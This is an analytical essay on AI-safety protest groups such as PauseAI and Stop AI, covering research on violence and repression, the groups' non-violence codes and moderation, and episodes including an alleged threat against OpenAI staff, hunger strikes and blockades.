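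Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) came closest to addressing the question about flanks when they studied whether a simultaneous armed struggle helps a mostly non-violent campaign. They found no benefit across 106 campaigns. Campaigns with a simultaneous armed struggle tended to have fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants succeeded less often.

All these campaigns sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or create a new state, whereas AI-safety groups want laws and a treaty, mostly from elected governments. The violent campaigns were also wars with at least a thousand battle deaths, so the comparison includes nothing like a lone attack on an executive. The success rates are therefore a very weak guide to PauseAI's chances. Its largest march drew around 1,000 people, which would barely have met the dataset's minimum size for a non-violent campaign.

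The argument about participation applies better to AI. A parent or a civil servant can join a lawful march at little risk, but may stay away if the movement seems dangerous. It also matters whether people change sides, since researchers at AI companies can support regulation, leak evidence of danger or resign. Some already share the activists' fear of extinction, but threats against their offices give them a strong reason not to be seen with the activists.

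### What calling a group terrorist does

Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter, in *Is terrorism necessarily violent?*, tested whether people accept the word "terrorism" for non-violent acts. In May 2022 they gave 2,005 Israeli Jews a sentence in which Israeli leaders condemned a Palestinian act. The act was either an attempt to kill and injure civilians or one of three non-violent acts: promoting an economic boycott, petitioning the international court in The Hague, or building illegally in the West Bank. Half the participants read a version that called the act a form of terror, such as "economic terror".

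On a ten-point scale, the label raised agreement that the non-violent acts were terrorism from 6.4 to 6.8. It had no clear effect on whether people thought the acts were legitimate, and its effect on support for using force against them could have been due to chance. Whether the Palestinians used violence had about five times the effect of the label, with people rating non-violent acts 1.8 points lower than violent ones. This is mildly encouraging for AI-safety groups, since it suggests that staying non-violent matters more than what opponents call them.

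The label had a larger effect on people in the political centre than on respondents overall. With the label, 53% of centrists strongly supported using force against the non-violent acts, compared with 38% without it. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter had predicted that the effect would be largest on either the right or the left, so the result for centrists was unexpected and needs to be replicated, though they found a similar pattern, with milder judgments, when they asked Americans about Iran.

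Israelis were judging an enemy in a long and violent conflict, so their high scores don't show how people would judge a march in London. The effect on centrists may still carry over to the debate about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. If the label most influences people without firm loyalties, it could affect opinion more on AI than on issues where nearly everyone has taken a side.

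Earlier experiments on labelling produced mixed results. Baele and colleagues (2019) found that words such as "terrorist" made people judge violence more harshly and support tougher policies, while Feick and colleagues (2021) found that such labels hardly changed how threatened people felt. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter suggest that people already think of violence as terrorism, so the word adds little. If they are right, the label would change few people's views of the attack on Altman's home but might change more people's views of a sit-in.

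Hostile descriptions may affect people's behaviour less than their opinions. In *Do Words Matter?* (2026), 1,907 people earned money by completing a task, read a news-style story about climate activists and decided how much to give to a climate charity. Those who read a negative version gave slightly less than those who read a neutral one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Showing people a single story is a weak test of how a label affects them when they see it for years. British newspapers used the term "eco-zealots" in 1,353 articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil. The *Daily Mail*, which used it most, gave the name "vigilantes" to people who sawed down traffic cameras in protest at a London vehicle charge, and quoted members of the public who called them heroes. The newspaper evidently did not object to lawbreaking as such. Readers may be just as selective. In a Dutch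 experiment, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found more support for the same protest when the protesters opposed environmental policies than when they favoured them.

In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29% of British people thought prison was the right punishment for a non-violent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road. A year later, a majority in another poll welcomed long sentences for Just Stop Oil activists. The group's bad reputation may explain the difference, but the polls asked different questions, and the second was about a real case that judges had already decided.

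### Whether repression shrinks a movement or hardens it

Repression here means anything the authorities do to prevent or restrict protest, from surveillance to prison. Studies that compare countries disagree on whether it reduces violence against governments, increases it or makes no difference. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* (Bartusevičius, van Leeuwen and Petersen, 2023) looked at individuals instead, using surveys of 139,266 people in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the largest set of surveys, people who felt least free were about four percentage points more likely to say they would use political violence than people who felt completely free.

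The researchers couldn't randomly subject people to repression, so they tested the effect of reminding people of it. In Venezuela and Nicaragua, half of the participants answered 39 questions about abuses by the authorities before saying whether they would use violence, and the other half answered them afterwards. The reminder raised the share who said they would use violence from 16% to 22% in Venezuela and from 5% to 10% in Nicaragua. In another experiment, participants read about a police killing during a protest. Their willingness to use violence was about a fifth lower in Venezuela and more than a third lower in Nicaragua if the president promised an investigation.

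These results are hard to apply to AI-safety activists. About a third of the Venezuelans said police or others working for the government had beaten them. An American whose planning meeting appears in a police bulletin has suffered much less, may never learn of it, and can sue or vote.

Extinction Rebellion is a closer match. For *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,375 people on the group's British mailing list, of whom 34% reported surveillance and 13% an arrest. Those who had experienced more repression were more willing to take part in rule-breaking protests such as roadblocks, and this experience was the strongest predictor of willingness in the analysis. Expecting repression had no clear overall effect. People who expected it tended to feel more anger and contempt, which predicted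 greater willingness to break rules, but also more fear, which predicted less.

The survey doesn't show that arrests radicalised the respondents, because people who are keen to block roads are more likely both to have been arrested and to want to do it again. Fewer than 1% of those invited gave usable answers, and the median age of those who did was 63. People frightened away by the police had probably left the mailing list, so the survey would tend to miss them. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues also didn't ask about violence, which they considered rare in the British climate movement.

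Repression can also shrink a movement while making it more radical. At the end of 2022, Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop disrupting the public. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, less than a year after judges sentenced five of its activists to four or five years in prison, though the group said it stopped because it had won. Meanwhile, some British climate activists turned to secret sabotage.

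Whether such a trade makes people safer depends on how many members leave and how much the violent proportion grows among those who stay. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, of whom one in 1,000 would use violence. If a crackdown drives away half the members but triples that proportion among the rest, the number of dangerous members rises from 10 to 15. If the proportion rises by only half, the number falls to 7.5. Nobody has measured either change for an AI-safety group. People who leave may also take their fears to places without moderators.

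In *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’*, Uysal, Drury and Acar (2025) surveyed 3,833 people in Germany, Turkey and Britain, nearly nine in ten of them German. They found little support for a popular explanation for hardening, that people turn to extreme tactics when peaceful methods seem useless and they have nothing to lose. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's argument about closed institutions is similar to this explanation. Willingness to join confrontational protests depended on thinking that confrontation works and that violence at protests is legitimate, not on thinking that peaceful protests fail. People who distrusted politicians were more likely to see such violence as legitimate, so distrust may still matter indirectly.

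Uysal and colleagues studied confrontations such as clashes with police, not planned killings, and their surveys can't show which attitude came first. But if the pattern holds for AI, reassuring a frightened volunteer that petitions work won't be enough, because he could believe that and still think an attack would work.

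## How activist groups set and enforce rules against violence

Rules against violence are useful partly because an activist group can enforce them against someone it hasn't persuaded. A frightened volunteer may still believe an attack would work after the group has argued otherwise, but the group can reject his placard, close his account, expel him or call the police.

### What the groups forbid

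People who join a PauseAI demonstration accept the eight pledges in the group's *Protesters Code of Conduct*. They promise to avoid "physical or verbal aggression", to obey the law, and to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police immediately. In the last pledge, "Action over doom", they agree to concentrate on solutions and create a hopeful atmosphere. The code gives a practical reason for non-violence, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI added a moral reason, that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for".

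A second document, PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, covers all the group's events and forums. It bans threats, stalking, intimidation and sharing someone's private information. Penalties range from an informal conversation, through warnings and suspensions, to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. Most of the code concerns how members treat one another. It doesn't mention posts that praise an attack on an outsider, or argue that one would be justified, without threatening anybody. To act on such a post, a moderator would need another rule, like the ban on joking about violence that Nirit Weiss-Blatt has described.

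After an alleged threat against OpenAI staff in November 2025, PauseAI US explained its rules in a statement that circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Volunteers must sign an agreement to stay non-violent and obey the law. Before a protest, organisers consult the authorities and the building's security staff, and they assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. They also check every sign and reject any that could unintentionally suggest violence, such as one showing blood. The group also forbids figures of speech that someone could take as a threat.

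Stop AI promises to be non-violent, but it does not promise to obey the law. In its proposal for a ban on AGI, it calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization". On its website, which UnHerd quotes, the group argues that non-violent movements can succeed quickly when enough people cooperate. Stop AI recommends tactics such as blocking an office door, which would break PauseAI's rules.

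| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Forbidden, including verbal aggression | Forbidden, along with signs or phrases that suggest it | Forbidden |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden at protests | Forbidden | Allowed if non-violent |
| Entry | Public forum; volunteers get a one-to-one call | Signed agreement for volunteers | Public forum |
| Strongest known sanction | Permanent ban and referral to the authorities | Expulsion | Expulsion and a warning to police |

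### Where the methods come from

Most of these methods are older than the AI groups. In Nashville in 1959 and 1960, the minister James Lawson trained students for sit-ins at segregated lunch counters. Some played hostile customers who insulted and shoved the others, who practised not hitting back. Volunteers for the 1963 civil-rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, signed cards promising to refrain from violence of "fist, tongue, or heart", so their pledge covered words as well as physical acts. Later that year Bayard Rustin recruited off-duty Black police officers to serve as unarmed marshals at the March on Washington, which he organised.

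The Clamshell Alliance, which organised the 1977 occupation at Seabrook, also divided the occupiers into *affinity groups* of roughly ten to twenty people who had trained together. Each group sent a spokesperson to joint meetings, and some of its members stayed outside the site to support the others if police arrested them. Such groups make discipline easier because members notice when a friend is losing his temper, or when the person urging the crowd to throw something is a stranger.

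Despite this structure, the Alliance's members quarrelled about tactics. In 1978 its leaders replaced a planned occupation with a legal rally. Members who wanted to go further formed a rival organisation, and in October 1979 its supporters tried to cut through the plant's fence while police beat them back. The founders of Stop AI later left PauseAI over a similar disagreement.

Extinction Rebellion, which also uses affinity groups, has a *Rebel Code* that forbids "physical or verbal" violence, weapons, alcohol and illegal drugs. Anyone who breaks it may have to leave. The code also aims to attract the many people the movement needs. Animal Rebellion, an animal-rights group that borrowed much of this model, extended the rules to online conversation. Its *Volunteer Agreement & other Policies* requires volunteers to accept a code of conduct for group chats and, if necessary, a process for resolving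 conflicts.

A weakness of this model is that small groups can choose their own actions. In October 2019 a few Extinction Rebellion members climbed onto trains in east London during the morning rush hour, although most members who answered an internal poll had opposed disrupting the Underground. Angry commuters dragged them down, and a video showed one protester, who had presumably agreed to the same code as everyone else, kicking at a man climbing up after him. Training helps people stay calm when provoked, but it helps less if they have chosen a situation where a fight is likely.

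PauseAI and Stop AI seem to train people for different work. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI conference, mentions sign-making, meetings, a protest and training in lobbying, and praises local organisers for pestering their representatives. That fits a group that obeys the law. Unlike people visiting a congressional office, Stop AI's members need to practise being dragged away, because police arrest them.

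### Screening and moderation

According to PauseAI's *Organization*, new volunteers are invited to a one-to-one call after they sign up. A call may reveal that someone is in distress or wants to talk about weapons, but a person who hides his intentions will probably pass. The calls also don't screen people who use the public forum without volunteering. PauseAI chose to be this open, and its stated values include "Anyone can contribute" and "Transparency by default". A small group with little money needs a cheap way to find recruits, and a public forum provides one, but it also lets in people the group knows nothing about.

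Moderators do most of the screening. Under PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, they watch the Discord server day to day and pass any concern to a designated person, who decides whether to contact the police. A concern can be as slight as distress, fear or a sudden change in behaviour. The protocol is mainly meant to protect members, especially minors, from harm, but it would also give moderators a reason to check on a terrified user who had not yet said anything violent.

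The protocol has two gaps that matter for violence. First, it requires moderators to promptly remove content that poses a risk but does not explicitly require them to save a copy. The deletion of Moreno-Gama's messages shows why saving a copy matters. The designated person must keep a written record, in the user's own words where possible, which partly fills this gap. Second, PauseAI says there must always be an independent route for complaints about senior leaders, but both the protocol and the general code list the outside contact as "to be confirmed".

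Banning someone has a drawback even when he deserves it, because the moderators can no longer see what he writes. PauseAI's rules allow intermediate steps, such as limiting a user to certain channels or making him agree to conditions. These steps let moderators keep monitoring him, but other users, some of them teenagers, must still share a server with him. If someone makes an explicit threat, banning him and reporting him to the police is clearly better than doing only one of the two. A private conversation is probably the better first response to an ambiguous remark.

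### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

The founders of Stop AI were involved with PauseAI groups beyond forum use. An early PauseAI team page lists Guido Reichstadter as the leader of a volunteer team. Sam Kirchner, who was organising protests under the name "No AGI", held a protest with PauseAI US outside OpenAI's offices on 12 February 2024. PauseAI US says it was the main organiser and that the protest followed its rules.

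The two men then wanted to do things those rules forbade, including chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstructing people on their way out. Holly Elmore refused to allow it. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. According to PauseAI US, Stop AI exists because of this refusal, and the two organisations have not worked together since.

In a 2024 Stop AI press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner said that PauseAI might seem radical "amongst AI people and techies" but not to the general public, and that the same was true of stopping AGI altogether. He also said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced humans in scientific discovery and took over their jobs.

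PauseAI US kept its promise to obey the law by expelling the two men, and the expulsion makes it easier to attribute the later arrests to the right group. But it also left two of the most impatient people in the movement running their own organisation, where neither had to answer to Elmore. She may have had no better choice, because if she had let them stay, they would presumably have blocked the doors anyway, under PauseAI US's name.

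A group that allows civil disobedience can offer such people a form of protest that goes further than a petition but is not violent. This is a fair argument for having an organisation like Stop AI as well as one like PauseAI. The argument holds only if the more confrontational group is at least as strict about violence, because it will attract people the other group has turned away.

### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

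Stop AI says that Kirchner assaulted another member in the week of 17 November 2025 after the member refused to give him access to the group's money. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Kirchner also made statements renouncing non-violence, and Hall began to fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

Stop AI blocked Kirchner's access to the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the assault. They say he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. They were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November and did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and no sign of him.

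Just before 11 a.m. that day, someone called 911 about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". In a police radio recording that WIRED heard, the speaker said the man might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, showed them three photographs of him, and advised them to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no indication of "active threat activity".

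Stop AI also alerted security staff at the major American AI companies and published a statement naming Kirchner. The group said it knew of no specific threat but worried that he might be a danger to himself or others. Earlier that day, he had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. In mid-April 2026, Goldman reported that he was still missing.

This is the best evidence that an AI-safety group will enforce its rule against violence even when doing so hurts the group. Stop AI reported its own co-founder to the police and warned companies that it had accused of trying to kill everyone. The episode also shows the limits of volunteers' judgment. On Thursday they thought he posed no immediate danger, but by the next afternoon hundreds of people were sheltering in their offices. The group's statement doesn't give the date of its first call to the police, so outsiders can't tell how quickly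 it acted.

Stop AI ended the statement by telling Kirchner "We care about you" and saying that, as far as it knew, he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. It followed this with a slogan, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on a forum where the statement appeared objected to the slogan because hundreds of people had just been afraid for their safety, and wrote that Kirchner's time working on AI had to be over. The objection to the slogan is fair. The personal message is easier to defend, because a missing man is more dangerous if he thinks he has nothing left to lose.

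Expulsion can take away someone's title and his access to a group's bank account, but it can't stop him from protesting in public, as Reichstadter's case shows. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 as well, and Goldman doesn't report why. He had stayed in the group for at least three months after his September 2024 remark about shooting AGI developers. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested four people for blocking the front doors of the company's headquarters. Reichstadter was one of them, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, and members of Stop AI were demonstrating at the same building.

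### Condemning the attack on Altman's home

After the attack in April 2026, PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, urged the authorities to hold those responsible to account "to the fullest extent of the law". Stop AI said its leaders' commitment to non-violence covered "both actions and statements", probably to distance the group from its founders' rhetoric.

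PauseAI promised to keep moderating its forums and to keep its standards clear, but it announced no new rule. The *Safeguarding Protocol* requires a review every year and after any significant incident, so the attack may have led to changes. But the protocol is undated and doesn't mention the attack, so it could have been written earlier.

Condemning an attack can also suggest a connection to it. A press statement puts the group's name next to the suspect's, and readers may wonder why the group is explaining itself. Elmore complained to Goldman of "being really smeared with a connection to this event" while she was answering reporters' questions about it. Silence would probably have been worse, because reporters had found Moreno-Gama's posts. PauseAI published the number of his messages and the warning he received, which gave critics something to use against the group but also gave reporters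 the facts they needed to distinguish a forum user from a member.

Deciding whether to condemn an attack is harder when the attacker has no tie to the group. If PauseAI condemned every shooting over a data centre, it would seem to accept some responsibility for people it had never met, but if it condemned only some, critics could take its silence about the others as approval. A group can avoid part of this difficulty by publishing a standing commitment to non-violence before any attack happens.

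### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

Around September 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders. The two organisations disagreed about whether a non-violent group may attack the character of people who work at AI companies. Neither accused the other of violence.

Readers discussing *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote PauseAI as saying that activists should criticise harmful actions but "not make humans the problem". PauseAI argued that attacks on character conflicted with its commitment to non-violence. Elmore is much harsher. One reader quotes her as writing, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She has also called for something like the Nuremberg trials for people who develop AI.

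PauseAI treats criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, which several readers thought absurd. They have a point, since the public needs to judge whether the people building a dangerous technology are honest. But PauseAI's view has a precedent in Martin Luther King's teaching that non-violent resistance should be directed against evil itself, not against the people doing it. Even if insults are not violence, PauseAI's rule against such criticism has a practical justification, because blaming individuals may make angry supporters more likely to want retaliation.

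The readers also argued about Elmore's call for trials. One thought it was an indirect call for violence, through the state. Another replied that civilised societies hold criminal trials instead of resorting to violence. The second reader is right about trials in general, and demanding prosecution is not violent extremism by any sensible definition. But Nuremberg is a poor comparison for a group that rejects signs with blood on them, because many people associate Nuremberg with hangings.

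Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties", though he did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasons. Others suspected money was involved. One reader said the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, had refused to fund advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, and defined this broadly enough to include jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. If this is true, a group can lose its income over language that no court would punish, and funders would be enforcing stricter rules than the groups themselves.

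PauseAI had already tried to distinguish itself from PauseAI US. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes noted that PauseAI US was a separate entity with different leaders and a different approach. Most people will overlook such a note as long as both organisations use the same name.

### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike is lawful, so it appeals to people who want to do more than march but won't block a door. In September 2025 Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi fainted and then stopped on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025), while Sheremet planned to continue.

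Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a demand that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might agree to within a few weeks. He hoped more people would risk their bodies or their freedom, and he expected protests to become more drastic as people grew more desperate.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He wants the company to stop working on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists other demands, including that Anthropic stop training AI altogether and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender also wants all the company's products to carry a message titled "AI might kill everyone". A second person joined him on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with him around a table of empty plates. He was still fasting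 on 2 December, the tenth day, when he spoke to Pho (2026) for *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

People who share the hunger strikers' fear of AI disagree about the tactic. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* argued in 2025 that such a strike could work only by forcing the company to act or by attracting attention. The commenter thought the first was impossible and the second very unlikely, because the public wasn't interested in AI safety and only people who already agreed would notice. The prediction about attention now looks wrong, since Callender's strike made the technology news within days. But coverage doesn't necessarily persuade people. A hunger strike shows how strongly someone believes something, and a reader who thinks the belief is foolish may just feel sorry for the striker.

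The greater danger is that a hunger striker dies. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981, after 46 to 73 days without food, and their deaths brought recruits to the armed movement they belonged to. Callender seems to have planned against this by publishing eight conditions, any one of which would end his strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). He would stop, for example, if his health fell below limits he has set or if he found a better use for his time. These conditions make it much less likely that the movement will get a martyr, but they also reduce the pressure on Anthropic, since the company can expect him to stop.

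### Blockades

Blockades have led to more serious legal trouble. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term on 14 August 2026 because she and other Stop AI members had chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's offices. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest. But police had jailed Reichstadter the previous December, so Kaufmyn may instead be the first to serve a sentence. She said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm".

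The police treated the blockade at Anthropic in November 2026 as a minor matter. An officer said the four people they arrested would be released with a ticket and a court date. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported a protest in New York at the same time.

People who favour blockades think marches are too easy to ignore, and that activists who expect extinction should be willing to risk a few days in jail. Pho describes AI-safety advocates as reluctant to take drastic action despite how urgent they say the danger is. Critics could take that reluctance as a sign of insincerity, but it is also evidence against the charge that expecting extinction makes people extreme.

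The arguments against blockades concern both public support and safety. A chained door can trap people during a fire, so PauseAI US has good reason to object to obstructing the exit. It can also frighten them. After the November 2025 lockdown, an OpenAI employee who saw a stranger chaining the door could not have known that he was peaceful. Protesters can make the same point with much less risk by sitting in front of one entrance, leaving another free and telling building security in advance.

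Even a lawful act can alarm people if it surprises them. Earlier that month, a member of Stop AI's legal defence team had gone on stage during a public interview with Altman to serve him with a subpoena. Someone in Altman's position could easily mistake a man rushing towards him for an attacker.

### Rules about conduct and warnings of extinction

Weiss-Blatt complains that none of these rules changes the message. She pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how soon extinction might come and holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". PauseAI US would reject a placard with blood on it but allow that sign, which could frighten a reader far more. Weiss-Blatt asked how long people who fuel panic about AI could expect to avoid responsibility for the consequences, "especially for the most vulnerable".

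She is largely right about what the rules cover. They restrict members' actions and threats but let members predict that everyone will die. The groups could hardly forbid that prediction, because it is the reason they exist. PauseAI comes closest to addressing her complaint in its "Action over doom" pledge, where it asks protesters to talk about what people can do. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* also describes many people in the industry as trapped in a race they can't stop, which gives an angry reader less reason to hate them.

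The groups' main answer, as Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI put it, is that organising gives frightened people something to do other than violence. It is still uncertain whether activism works as an outlet, but this answer explains why the groups don't turn away anxious newcomers after an attack. Sizemore also told Goldman that some members had become worried about being associated with the attack. If the calmest members leave, the rest will find the rules harder to enforce.

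Some sympathisers think the groups' restraint makes their warning less believable. One commenter on PauseAI's break with PauseAI US argued that people who felt their lives were in danger would not stop at asking for a debate, and that the natural response to "these people are going to kill you" has "no upper bound". A volunteer who thinks this way will take a rule about keeping the pavement clear as proof that the organisers don't mean what they say. Kaufmyn, who spent a week in jail, answered that doubt better than any code of conduct could, because she showed she was serious without hurting anyone.
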